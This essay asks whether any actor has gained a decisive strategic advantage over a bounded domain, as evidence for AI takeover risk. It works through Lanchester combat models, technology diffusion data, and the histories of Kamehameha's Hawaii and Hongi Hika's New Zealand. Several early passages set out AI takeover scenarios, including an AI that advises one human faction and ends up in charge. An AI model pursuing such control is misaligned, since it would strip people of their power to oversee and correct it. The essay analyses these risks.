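# Has any actor gained a decisive strategic advantage over less than the whole world?

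## What the question asks and what would count as a case

In debates about AI risk, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead over everyone else large enough to let its holder take control of the world. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether one AI project could get so far ahead of its rivals that it gained technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He thought the answer depended largely on how fast AI improved. If the leading project went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, its nearest competitor would probably not have begun that transition by the time the leader finished. If the transition took decades, several projects could be going through it at once, and none might ever gain a large lead.

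The words "and other" allow historical examples to rest on wealth, geography, secrecy or discipline as well as weapons. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the period. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, says that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than destruction, since an actor that could ruin everyone else might still be unable to rule them.

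Bostrom pairs the advantage with an outcome he calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) describes this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. The idea is broader than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else, provided that it can solve the coordination problems that separate states cannot. A decisive strategic advantage is one route to a singleton, but a singleton could also come about by agreement, without anyone having had a lead.

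### Grace's question and the first replies

Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so there is no global case to study. Katja Grace (2014) led an online reading group on Bostrom's book through weekly posts. In one of them, *Superintelligence 7*, her first suggested topic for further research was when anyone had gained a decisive strategic advantage on a smaller scale, and whether we could learn from such cases what a project would need to gain one over the world.

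The highest-voted answers in the comments concerned the Spanish in sixteenth-century America. Joshua Fox proposed this case, arguing that a few hundred men with better technology had conquered one large empire in Mexico under Cortés and another in Peru under Pizarro, and that succeeding twice made luck a poor explanation. SteveG did not think these victories proved that the Spaniards had held a decisive advantage, because they had killed or taken hostage the opposing leaders and had carried diseases to which they were themselves immune. An anonymous commenter added that the Spanish side numbered far more than a few hundred, since many local rebels had joined it.

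About five years later, Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, answered that last objection. He argued that an AI that took over the world would have local help too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions, in which the AI advised one of them and somehow ended up in charge.

The objection about disease is weaker than the one about allies. Immunity to a disease is an advantage, and Bostrom's wording doesn't require the holder to have planned it. But if most of the soldiers were local, it is unclear whose superiority won the war. Kokotajlo's reply is more about what a takeover might look like than about how strong the Spaniards were before they had allies.

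### Having an advantage and using it

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage by ability alone. He treats whether the holder would use it as a separate question, which he illustrates with the years from 1945 to 1949, when the United States had the only atomic bombs and did not try to rule the world with them.

He gives several reasons why a human organisation might hold back. People and states usually get less out of each extra unit of resources, so they will not risk everything they have for a chance at much more. They follow rules that forbid certain acts whatever the payoff. They can't foresee how an unprecedented seizure of power would turn out, and the losses from conquest can outweigh the gains. Conspirators may also distrust one another. Suppose sixty members of a group of a hundred could seize power and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same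 to the remaining twenty-five, and so on, so each of the original hundred has a reason to leave the existing rules alone.

Govind Pimpale rejects this separation of ability from will. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first part of a blog series, he says the holder must have both the unilateral ability and the "plausible political will" to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own, while continuing its own development. He reasons that a course of action an actor would never take, even in retaliation, can hardly count as a decisive advantage. For example, a terrorist group might be willing to use a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a chosen few, but a democratic government would not. On his definition, the weapon would therefore give a decisive advantage only to the terrorist group.

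Including will in a definition of power has some merit, since a threat that nobody believes does not make anyone back down, but will is unstable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states, which they call "trampling". One difficulty they describe is that a state's intentions can shift when its officials change, or when its current officials find dominance within reach. On Pimpale's definition, a government might therefore gain a decisive advantage from one year to the next with no change in its arsenal.

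Other writers have tightened the ability itself. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses the term for an actor with effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. Patell and Guest, who take their definition from forthcoming work by Coates, mean the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. (They also allow that adversaries might expect an American advantage to be temporary, which sits a little awkwardly with "indefinitely".)

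In studying history, it is much safer to count cases in which an actor took control and kept it. Those cases leave a record of battles, treaties and prices, whereas judging an unused advantage means arguing about what would have happened. This approach undercounts by Bostrom's standard, because it leaves out any actor that could have taken over and chose not to.

### Four tests for a local case

A local decisive advantage is a lead that lets one actor control a bounded domain against everyone else in it combined. The domain can be an archipelago, a system of states, a market or a city. To count as a case, a candidate has to pass four tests.

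1. There is one actor, meaning a ruler, state, firm or other body that can take a decision and carry it out. The European empires of 1900 governed much of the world between them, but they fail because they were competitors.
2. The domain has a real boundary, one that does not depend on who won. A king who dominated "the lands he conquered" fails, since his victories drew the line.
3. The actor is superior to all its rivals in the domain combined. The France of Louis XIV was the strongest state in Europe and fails, because coalitions of the others could fight it to a standstill.
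4. Control lasts about a generation, 25 years or more. Alexander the Great's empire fails: his generals were fighting over it within a few years of his death.

The requirement that there be a single actor sounds trivial for kings and companies, but Grace singled it out for AI. She noted that all the copies of an AI system might together be more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because different people would control different copies. She called this the usual outcome for new technologies.

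Twenty-five years is a choice, and other thresholds are defensible. No historical case could meet a standard of "indefinitely". Alexander, who held the Persian heartland for about seven years, would meet a five-year threshold, as would many firms with one successful product, and the cases would then mostly show what it takes to win. A threshold of a century would exclude most companies and nearly all personal regimes, and we would learn more from the remaining cases about succession and administration than about the initial lead. Twenty-five years, about a generation, gives rivals time to learn what the leader knows and is often long enough that the leader has to hand over to a successor. Whether a particular case lasted 23 years or 27 should make little difference.

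### Diffusion and balancing

Diffusion, the spread of a technology or method from the leader to others, is one of two processes that wear down almost every lead. It happens when the leader sells it, rivals copy or steal it, or people with the know-how move elsewhere. Fast diffusion shortens lead time, which is how long the leader has a capability before the next actor has it. In a guest note to Grace's post, Paul Christiano doubted that a small group could dominate through a new technology, roughly because technologies usually spread before that can happen.

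Rivals catch up at very different speeds. Bostrom writes that China kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years and made revealing the technique punishable by death. Around AD 300, a Japanese expedition seized some silkworm eggs and four young women, and forced the women to explain the craft. For six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to the missile with several independently aimed warheads, Bostrom puts the gap between the first superpower and the second at one to 60 months. Espionage and published information helped many of the followers, and knowing that something can be done also helps.

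A sixty-month lead is a fifth of the 25 years that the duration test requires. Before it ran out, the leader would have to turn it into something longer-lasting, such as territory, money or the power to stop others from catching up. An actor can also be the only one with a technique for a long time without controlling a domain. China's silk monopoly lasted many times longer than a generation, but it gave China no control over the Romans who bought the cloth.

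Diffusion does not necessarily get easier as the leader gets further ahead. Bostrom compares the follower to a racing cyclist who has dropped too far back for the riders in front to shelter him from the wind. A follower may see exactly what the leader has but lack the tools or training to use it.

Balancing is how rivals deliberately respond to a leader. They can combine against it, or each can build up its own strength. They may also strike early. Patell and Guest worry that fear of an American AI advantage could tempt other states into preventive war, even if such an advantage were technically impossible.

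Balancing still often fails, because each rival would rather somebody else bore the burden of the war, and a clever leader can buy off one rival while it fights another. The test of superiority therefore includes the word "combined". A leader that survives only because its rivals never unite may keep control for a long time, but it has not shown that it could beat them together.

### Boundaries and outside powers

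Anyone can find a domain that a favourite actor dominated if they define it narrowly enough to exclude the serious rivals. A firm with a tenth of the trade in soft drinks, for example, may have all the trade in one flavour. To avoid this, we can look for a boundary that existed before the contest and was hard to cross for reasons unconnected with the winner. Open sea, a mountain range or a legal border can be such a boundary, as can the lack of a ready substitute for a product. It also helps to ask who could have intervened at the time, and whether they could have got there. These tests still leave room for judgement, since a chain of islands, for instance, is a clearly separate domain only while few foreign ships call there.

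The other difficulty is that an actor can be supreme inside its domain but weak against someone outside it. An outside power is an actor from beyond the domain that is strong enough to end the leader's control, as when a government breaks up a company or a foreign navy deposes an island king. Bostrom similarly said that a government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. In the discussion under Grace's post, Christiano said he thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with seizing everyone else's.

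A case can still count if there is a power outside the domain, since nearly every domain smaller than the world has one. But the outside power changes what the case is evidence for. The leader may have lasted because it was unbeatable, or because a stronger neighbour was busy, indifferent or content with the arrangement, and people inside the domain may be unable to tell which for decades. Outsiders can also create the lead by selling a local ruler weapons that neither he nor his rivals can make. An actor that controlled the whole world would have no outsiders to threaten or supply it.

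## How big a lead has to be: simple models

To pass the third test, an actor has to be stronger than everyone else in its domain combined. Such an actor usually has fewer people than its rivals, so its superiority must come from the quality of its weapons, training or organisation. How much better these have to be depends on the kind of fighting. The standard formulas come from F. W. Lanchester, an English engineer who set them out in a 1916 book on air warfare.

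### Quality against numbers

Suppose a small force of A soldiers meets a large force of B. While fighting, each soldier in the small force puts α enemies out of action per day, and each soldier in the large force puts β out of action. The ratio α/β is the small force's advantage in quality.

In hand-to-hand combat on a narrow front, only some number k of pairs can fight at once, and everyone else waits behind them. The losses are then

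dA/dt = −βk and dB/dt = −αk.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dA/dB = β/α, which means that αA − βB stays constant during the battle. If this quantity is positive at the start, only the large force can run out of soldiers. This is Lanchester's linear law, in which a side's strength is its quality times its numbers. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) notes that artillery firing blindly into an area gives the same result, because a shell is more likely to hit someone when more people are there.

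With aimed fire, everyone can shoot at once, and each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA.

Dividing again gives αA dA = βB dB, and integrating shows that αA² − βB² stays constant. This is the square law, in which a force's strength is its quality times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and any given loss is a smaller fraction of it.

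If 200 soldiers fight 20,000, they are outnumbered 100 to 1. The two sides wipe each other out if the quality ratio in favor of the 200 is 100 under the linear law, or 100² = 10,000 under the square law. With twice that quality, the 200 win with 100 survivors under the linear law and about 141 under the square law.

The smaller side can do much better if it stops the enemy from concentrating. MacKay shows that, under the square law, an army that fights in N equal parts, one after another, has 1/N of its united strength. If the 20,000 arrive in 100 separate parties of 200, the break-even ratio falls from 10,000 to 100. Likewise, an actor facing ten rivals in its domain, each with an army the size of its own, needs a quality ratio of 100 if they fight together but only 10 if it can fight them one at a time. The third test therefore counts the rivals together.

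MacKay also doubts that the square law fits a few very well-armed soldiers facing a crowd, because the few have targets everywhere while most of the crowd can't use its weapons. In his equations for this situation, a quality ratio of 1,000 would let the 200 cut the 20,000 down to about 135 while losing half their own men. Under the ordinary square law, the 200 would lose with the same ratio.

### How well the laws fit real battles

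The best-known test of the square law uses data from Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces took from Japan in February and March 1945. Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, fitted the law to the number of American troops in action each day and judged the match good. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, repeated the exercise and found that Engel's curve accounted for 99.4% of the variation. The best linear-law curve in that paper managed 90%, but many other formulas also passed 99%. The test is much weaker than 99.4% suggests, because the model had to supply the Japanese half of the data. There are no daily figures for Japanese losses, only a starting force of about 21,500 and almost nobody left at the end.

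Engel's estimates do give a sense of scale. Each Japanese defender put about 0.054 Americans out of action per day, and each American about 0.011 Japanese, for a quality ratio of about five. The defenders had spent months preparing caves and bunkers. They faced about 73,000 Americans in all, 3.4 times their own number, and would have needed a ratio of roughly 11.5 to break even under the square law. (This is approximate, since some of the Americans landed several days into the battle.)

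Other battles fit less well. Bracken's analysis of the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 favoured the linear law, but Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used data from the whole campaign and concluded that neither law fitted. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes found that no basic law fitted particularly well or consistently beat the others. For Kursk, a tank battle fought in 1943, the linear law explained 62% of the variation and the square law 29% when Lucas and Dinges counted only the troops fighting each day.

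MacKay thinks we should expect a poor fit. The equations describe constant, tactically blind slaughter, and people rarely collect good daily figures in such conditions. Where good figures exist, they probably describe a series of smaller fights. There has also been little testing relative to the amount of theory, as the Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) points out.

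In Bracken's more general version, a side's strength is its quality multiplied by the nth power of its numbers, where the analyst estimates n from data. The linear law has n = 1 and the square law has n = 2. Estimates of n vary so much from battle to battle that MacKay thinks this type of model is of little use for predicting how a particular battle will turn out. He cites one set of estimates, from Hartley's study of a range of battles, that implies n is about 0.7. With that value, the 200 would need a quality ratio of only about 25.

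So at odds of 100 to one, the break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 25 to 10,000. The lower part of this range seems more plausible for a small force in a narrow place, or against an enemy that can't use all its soldiers at once. Even a ratio of 25 is five times the advantage the defenders of Iwo Jima had.

### Growth and lead time

How far ahead in time would an actor have to be to have such an advantage? Suppose that capability grows at a constant rate g, so that the leader's capability after t years is C·e^(gt). A follower on the same path, L years behind, has C·e^(g(t−L)). Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of

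e^(gL).

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) uses the same form for national productivity, with L as the delay in adopting new technology.

At 2% growth a year, a 30-year lead makes the leader e^0.6, or about 1.8 times, as capable as the follower. At 20% growth, the same lead makes the leader e^6, or about 400 times, as capable. But a three-year lead at 20% growth again gives a ratio of about 1.8, because growth is ten times as fast and the lead is a tenth as long. Faster progress increases the leader's advantage only if the lead shrinks by a smaller factor than growth speeds up. Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, who also studies AI progress, have both based arguments about AI on growth rates.

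The table gives the lead needed for each of the ratios above.

| Capability ratio | Lead at 2% growth | Lead at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 30 years | 3 years |
| 25 | 161 years | 16 years |
| 100 | 230 years | 23 years |
| 10,000 | 461 years | 46 years |

On the most generous of these estimates, even a 150-year lead at 2% growth would barely let 200 people match 20,000. If such small forces have won, either they were much further ahead in some particular weapon than in general, or they had help that the formula leaves out. The first is quite possible, since a society whose economy is less than twice as productive as its neighbour's may have guns when the neighbour has none.

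The formula also assumes both sides grow at the same rate. A follower that copies the leader can grow faster and close the gap, while a leader that reinvests its gains can widen it.

### When a small edge is enough

In Lanchester's equations the stronger side always wins. Real contests involve luck, and economists describe this with a contest success function, which turns the efforts of the two sides into chances of winning. Gordon Tullock introduced the usual form to study people spending money to win a prize such as a government favour. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied it to conflicts more widely, including wars, lawsuits and elections. If one side commits x and the other y, the first side's chance of winning is

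p = x^m / (x^m + y^m).

One can also read p as the share of the prize that the first side gets, which suits markets better than battles. The exponent m determines how much a given advantage matters.

| m | Chance with a 10% edge | Chance with twice the effort | Chance with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 91% |
| 3 | 57% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 72% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

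As m goes to infinity, any edge at all guarantees victory. Hirshleifer points out that this limit is Lanchester's model. A high m seems reasonable for a pitched battle on open ground, or for a market with increasing returns, where a firm's size makes its product cheaper or more useful. A low m better suits a long guerrilla war.

The exponent m also determines how much it matters whether rivals unite. In the version of the formula for many contestants, each contestant's chance of winning is its own effort to the power m, divided by the sum of all contestants' efforts, each raised to the power m. Suppose a leader has an effort of 2 and ten rivals have 1 each. With m = 10, the leader has a 99% chance if the rivals fight separately, but only about one in ten million if they pool their efforts into a single opponent with 10. With m = 1, its chance is 17% either way. Where small edges are decisive,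 a leader can therefore look unbeatable until its rivals form an alliance.

### Winning before rivals catch up

Whatever the ratio, a lead is decisive only if the leader can use it to win before its rivals catch up. If it takes b years to produce a new weapon in quantity and w years to fight the war, then b + w has to be less than the lead time L. With a five-year lead, two years of production and two years of war would fit. Fighting ten rivals one at a time lowers the quality that a small army needs, but at a year each, the wars would take ten years, which is longer than the lead.

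Under this condition, a short lead with fast growth is no longer equivalent to a long lead with slow growth. A three-year lead at 20% growth gives the same ratio as a 30-year lead at 2%, but the leader has only three years to act. The shorter lead is worth less unless production, transport and fighting have also become ten times as fast.

Data on civilian technologies give some idea of how long leads last. Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. The lag varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years in the working version of the paper. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones throughout the period.

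Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026) and found an average lag of 41 years. The average lag was 119 years for steam and motor ships, 51 for the telephone, 14 for personal computers, six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks. They estimate that lags are about two-thirds shorter for technologies invented a century later.

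These averages overstate how long a leader has, because its lead lasts only until the first serious rival catches up, and the averages include countries that were never going to be rivals. For the telephone, the fastest tenth of countries lagged by about a year or less. But a country can have a technology without using it much. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced ones do. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that gaps between countries in the use of a typical technology close by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. They found that gaps closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

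Weapons may behave differently from telephones. Buying a weapon is much quicker than learning to make it, so a rival can catch up on the battlefield while still depending on a foreign supplier.

### Allies, morale, surrender and division

The simplest versions of these models have two sides with fixed forces, but allies can matter more than any plausible difference in weapons. Suppose that each of the 200 newcomers is 100 times as effective as an enemy soldier. Fighting alone under the square law, they have 1% of the strength of the 20,000 enemy soldiers. Now add 20,000 local allies who are no better than the enemy. MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed army is its average quality times the square of its total numbers, which here is about twice the enemy's strength. The allies alone would have fought to a draw, so the newcomers tip a war that they would have lost by themselves.

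Morale matters because armies rarely fight to the last soldier. If the 20,000 flee after losing a tenth of their force, while the 200 keep fighting, the break-even quality ratio falls from 100 to 10 under the linear law and from 10,000 to 1,900 under the square law. Fear, surprise or the capture of a commander could therefore explain much of a victory that we might credit to weapons.

People also surrender without a fight. Tullock's formula can't explain this, because a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits anything at all. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts. In his version, a side that commits nothing still keeps something, because it takes the victor effort to find and seize every possession. In one of his examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first commits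 about 66, while the second commits nothing and keeps about 7% of the prize. He thinks this form suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. It would also suit a conquest that leaves the losers with land and followers, who might fight again within the 25 years that the duration test requires.

Finally, the models treat each side as a single decision-maker. A divided people may never field its full numbers, and some of its factions may prefer the newcomer to their neighbours. The side with the lead can also split, if its officers quarrel over the spoils or take their weapons and skills to a rival. Lanchester's equations also cover only the battle, and a force of 200 that had beaten 20,000 would still need enough people to govern the country.

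## Imported guns: Hawaii, New Zealand, Sudan and Ethiopia

A local ruler who buys better weapons from foreigners already has subjects and an army, so he does not have to govern a country with 200 people, but he cannot make the weapons himself. If his rivals can't make them either, whoever controls the supply may win, and his lead lasts until the others find a seller. From the 1780s, European and American ships carried muskets and cannon to several Pacific societies that had no metalworking. Hawaii ended up with one king, while New Zealand, where far more guns arrived, had decades of war and no single ruler.

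A musket of this period was a poor weapon for a lone fighter. He would struggle to hit anything more than 50 to 100 metres away, and reloading took a long series of steps with powder, ball and rod (Shaun Stockley, 2020). European armies made up for this by having hundreds of men fire together. Few Pacific war leaders had hundreds of muskets, at least at first.

### Kamehameha's conquest of Hawaii

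Four rulers divided the Hawaiian islands when James Cook's British expedition arrived in 1778. The most successful conqueror of the next decade was Kahekili of Maui. Paul D'Arcy's *Transforming Hawai‘i* (2018) describes how Kahekili invaded Oʻahu in 1783 and crushed a revolt there. By the end of 1786, he held every major island except Hawaii, the largest, and Kauaʻi, which his half-brother ruled. He did this with spears, clubs and slings, since trading ships began to call in numbers only in late 1787.

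Kamehameha was then one of three rival rulers on the island of Hawaii. He had won his part of the island in 1782 as the leader of a coalition of chiefs from the Kona coast. Several of these chiefs were older and more powerful than he was, and he governed largely as the coalition wished.

In March 1790, one of these chiefs attacked a small American schooner, the *Fair American*, because the captain of an earlier ship had beaten him. Only one of its six crew, Isaac Davis, survived. Kamehameha marched there with a large force and claimed Davis, the schooner and its cannon. Meanwhile another ship, the *Eleanora*, had anchored in Kealakekua Bay. To stop its captain from hearing of the attack, Kamehameha put the bay under a taboo and detained the boatswain, John Young, until the ship sailed without him. Davis and Young became Kamehameha's gunners and advisers.

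Later that year Kamehameha invaded Maui with about 8,000 men. After days of fighting, the defenders retreated into the narrow ʻĪao Valley, where Davis and Young fired the cannon into their packed ranks. People remembered the battle as the damming of the waters, because bodies blocked the stream. D'Arcy notes that as few as 100 bodies could have dammed the upper stream, and that every important Maui chief escaped.

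Kamehameha lost Maui within about a year. Keōua, a rival on his home island, attacked his lands and drew him back. Keōua's men rushed the cannon while its crew were reloading and captured it. The next day they also seized muskets, which they used until the powder ran out. Then Kahekili joined forces with his half-brother Kaʻeokulani of Kauaʻi, and Kamehameha abandoned Maui and Molokaʻi without a fight to defend Hawaii. A sea battle in 1791, with cannon and foreign gunners on both sides, sent the two allies home, but Kamehameha did not follow them.

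Kamehameha got rid of Keōua without a battle. A volcanic eruption had already killed part of Keōua's army (figures range from 80 to 2,000 dead). Kamehameha invited Keōua to visit a new temple, and his men killed Keōua when he arrived.

Kahekili died in July 1794. By the end of the year, his son Kalanikūpule was at war with Kaʻeokulani. Kalanikūpule promised 400 hogs to the crews of visiting ships, who fired on Kaʻeokulani's army from boats in the harbour at ʻAiea, on Oʻahu. Kaʻeokulani lost the battle and was killed. A few weeks of fighting had killed one of Kamehameha's two strongest enemies and weakened the other. In 1795 Kamehameha retook Maui and landed on Oʻahu with about 10,000 men. One of his own commanders, Kaʻiana, defected to the defenders, but Kamehameha's army drove them up the Nuʻuanu Valley to the cliffs at its head, where many fell to their deaths. D'Arcy estimates that 300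 to 500 of the defenders died, while some popular accounts give figures in the thousands.

That left Kauaʻi and its small neighbour Niʻihau. Kamehameha tried twice to invade, but rough seas turned back his fleet in 1796, and in 1804 an epidemic struck the army he had assembled on Oʻahu. In 1810 Kaumualiʻi, the ruler of Kauaʻi, came to Honolulu and accepted him as overlord. *Weapons and Warfare*, a military history site, describes the arrangement as a client kingship in which Kaumualiʻi kept his islands and avoided a third invasion.

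Kamehameha died in 1819 and his son succeeded him. A revolt on Kauaʻi failed in 1824. The kingdom lasted until 1893, when a group of mainly American and European residents overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani while American marines were ashore. That was 98 years after Nuʻuanu and 83 years after Kauaʻi submitted.

### How much the guns mattered in Hawaii

Kamehameha's conquests coincided with growing European contact. D'Arcy notes in *Warfare and state formation in Hawaii* that many people have therefore credited his success to European weapons and ideas. *Weapons and Warfare*, for example, argues that firearms did much to make unification possible.

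D'Arcy thinks guns were not, and could not have been, so decisive. According to one second-hand account, Kamehameha had 5,000 muskets by 1795, but D'Arcy considers 600 more likely, and visiting captains in the 1790s never reported seeing more than 20 or 30 in one place. With 600 muskets in an army of 10,000, about one man in 17 would have had one. Opponents also quickly learned to avoid musket fire. In one campaign, Keōua's men dug small holes and squatted in them when they saw the flash of a musket's priming powder. Wendy Pond, in *Martial arts*, mentions a commander who reportedly told his men to throw themselves down at the flash, then charge while the enemy reloaded.

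This argument is convincing for the fighting against Keōua, whom Kamehameha could not fully defeat even though he had nearly all the guns. It is weaker for ʻĪao, where one well-placed cannon broke a defence that had held against thousands of men. But an advantage that depended on a narrow valley, and won an island for only a year, was not decisive. The most important change between 1791, when Kamehameha gave up Maui, and 1795, when he retook it, was that his enemies had started fighting each other.

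Kahekili had come close to uniting the islands without guns, which is further evidence that they were not essential. D'Arcy thinks he failed because he expanded too fast and treated the people of Oʻahu so brutally that he could not rely on them.

### Hongi Hika and the Musket Wars

Māori first used muskets in battle in 1807 or 1808, and the side that had them lost. Fighters from Ngāpuhi, an iwi (tribe) in the far north of New Zealand, brought a few to Moremonui, where Ngāti Whātua ambushed them and killed between 150 and 300 of about 500 men. Hongi Hika, one of the survivors, concluded that he needed many more muskets.

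The Bay of Islands, in Ngāpuhi territory, was the main stopping place for foreign ships, and Hongi protected the missionaries who settled there. In 1820 he travelled to England with one of them, Thomas Kendall, where they met King George IV, who gave Hongi a suit of armour. On the way home, Hongi collected muskets in Sydney, probably 300 to 500, and he returned to the Bay of Islands in July 1821.

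That September he besieged Mauinaina, a fortified settlement in what is now Auckland, with about 2,000 fighters and reportedly 1,000 muskets. His men took it and massacred the inhabitants. He then defeated a people near the Thames estuary, followed by the Waikato tribes in 1822, the Te Arawa people of Rotorua in 1823, and in 1825 Ngāti Whātua, who had beaten Ngāpuhi at Moremonui.

If these figures are roughly right, half of Hongi's army had muskets, about eight times the share in Kamehameha's. *The Musket Wars*, a series by New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, presents the theory that Hongi's massed volleys made him almost unbeatable. It then gives the objection that guns were too unreliable for this, quoting D'Arcy on musketeers across the Pacific whose opponents rushed them between shots. This objection is weaker for 1,000 muskets than for 20, because some men can fire while others reload.

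But Hongi was fighting roughly one enemy a year, and the tribes he had not yet reached were buying guns. Many traded flax for them. Merchants in Sydney wanted New Zealand flax fibre for rope, and any community with a swamp and enough labour could produce it. Whole villages moved closer to the swamps to scrape leaves. Captives taken in war did much of the work, so a tribe that raided successfully with a few muskets could use its captives' labour to get more. By the late 1820s, traders were living at harbours such as Kāwhia, on the Waikato tribes' coast.

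In 1826 Waikato fighters killed Pōmare, another leading Ngāpuhi chief, when he raided their territory. Hongi died in March 1828 from a gunshot wound he had received the year before. Within a few years, nearly every large tribe had muskets and had rebuilt its forts to withstand them. Attacks became more dangerous and often failed. Exhaustion and the spread of Christianity also helped reduce the fighting, although some continued into the 1840s. In 1840 many chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain, which then claimed sovereignty over the whole country.

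Nobody counted the dead at the time, and estimates range from 20,000 to 40,000. Perhaps another 30,000 people became slaves or had to leave their land. Historians often guess that the Māori population was around 100,000 before the wars, so the higher estimate would mean that fighting killed two people in five. Disease was also killing many people then, and deaths from the two causes are hard to separate.

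Historians disagree about whether muskets caused these wars. NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* reports the historian Angela Ballara's argument that the wars would have happened anyway, because tribes already settled disputes by fighting, and that muskets only made them more destructive. Hepburn-Roper (2022), in *Firearms on the fringe of empire*, gives contact with Europeans a larger role and says that it transformed Māori society as well as warfare. Even if Ballara is right about the cause, Hongi's run of victories between 1821 and 1825 is hard to explain without muskets.

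### Why only Hawaii got a king

The number of sellers explains part of the difference. Ships visiting Hawaii mostly used Kealakekua Bay, Waikiki, and Waimea on Kauaʻi. Kamehameha controlled Kealakekua Bay from 1782 and Waikiki from 1795. New Zealand has a far longer coastline, and Ngāpuhi's hold on the best-known harbour mattered less as traders settled elsewhere.

Control of the ports probably did more to keep Kamehameha in power than to put him there, since his rivals could also buy European weapons. D'Arcy finds that no Hawaiian ruler had a decisive advantage in these weapons during the early years of the trade. In 1793 even the governor of Kauaʻi had seven Europeans in his service.

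Guns were also easier to buy in New Zealand. Hawaiian chiefs controlled much of the trade at the main anchorages and could close a bay, as Kamehameha did in 1790, but no Māori chief could close the whole coast. The British government couldn't stop the sellers either. According to Te Papa, the national museum, Britain had no legal power before 1840 to make its citizens in New Zealand obey British laws.

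The two men differed most in what they did after winning. Hongi's armies avenged old defeats, took captives and went home. Ngāpuhi was a group of related clans whose chiefs each decided whether to join a campaign, and it had no officials to send to a conquered district.

Hawaiian rulers already had a system of districts, tribute and appointed chiefs, and Kamehameha used it carefully. In 1790 he gained Molokaʻi without violence, after talks with its chiefs, according to Wolforth. He married Keōpūolani, who had very high rank and ties to the ruling families of Hawaii and Maui, and their son became the next king. He gave most of his home island to trusted supporters. He put Kaʻiana, whom he didn't trust, in a district between two of the most loyal ones, but Kaʻiana still deserted him. From 1802 to 1812, John Young governed the island of Hawaii for him.

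In New Zealand, groups without a government could still conquer people who had no guns and did not fight back. In 1835 two tribes from the North Island, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, invaded the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres to the east. The Moriori who lived there had a law against killing. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved about 1,700, then fought each other over the islands.

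Here is how Hawaii and New Zealand do on the four tests.

| Test | Kamehameha in Hawaii | Hongi Hika in New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| One actor | Passes | Doubtful, since Ngāpuhi chiefs acted separately |
| Real boundary | Passes: open ocean | Passes: open ocean |
| Superior to all rivals combined | Fails in 1791, probably passes from 1795 | Fails |
| Lasts 25 years | Passes: 83 years from 1810 | Fails: a lead of about five years |

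The third result for Hawaii is only probable. After 1795 Kamehameha's only remaining rival was Kauaʻi, which had far fewer people. Weather and disease stopped his invasions, but the two sides never fought the battle that would have settled the matter. In 1791 he was plainly not stronger than his enemies combined. He became stronger than them by surviving until they split, which makes Hawaii a weaker example of a technological lead than it first appears.

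The kingdom also depended on the restraint of outside powers. In 1843 a British naval captain, Lord George Paulet, took over its government for five months, until his superior returned it to the Hawaiians. Britain and France recognised Hawaiian independence later that year, though either could have ended it.

### Tahiti, Tonga and Fiji

Three other Pacific cases provide a rough check on this explanation.

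In Tahiti, the Pōmare family controlled Matavai Bay, where most British ships called. Some of the *Bounty* mutineers fought for them, and missionaries later settled under their protection. But rivals drove Pōmare II into exile in 1808. He won the island back in 1815 with muskets and an army of Christian converts, and issued a written law code in 1819. France imposed a protectorate in 1842. This case fits fairly well, because the Pōmares had the best port for decades but their rule became secure only when they also had a religious following and the beginnings of a government.

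In Tonga, a chief called Fīnau ʻUlukālala captured a British ship, the *Port-au-Prince*, in 1806. He gained its cannon and several of its crew, much as Kamehameha had gained Davis and the *Fair American*. He used the cannon to destroy a fort on the main island, Tongatapu, but even with the captured cannon and foreign gunners, he never ruled all of Tonga. Another chief, Tāufaʻāhau, finished uniting the islands in 1852 with the support of Methodist missionaries, and his descendants still reign.

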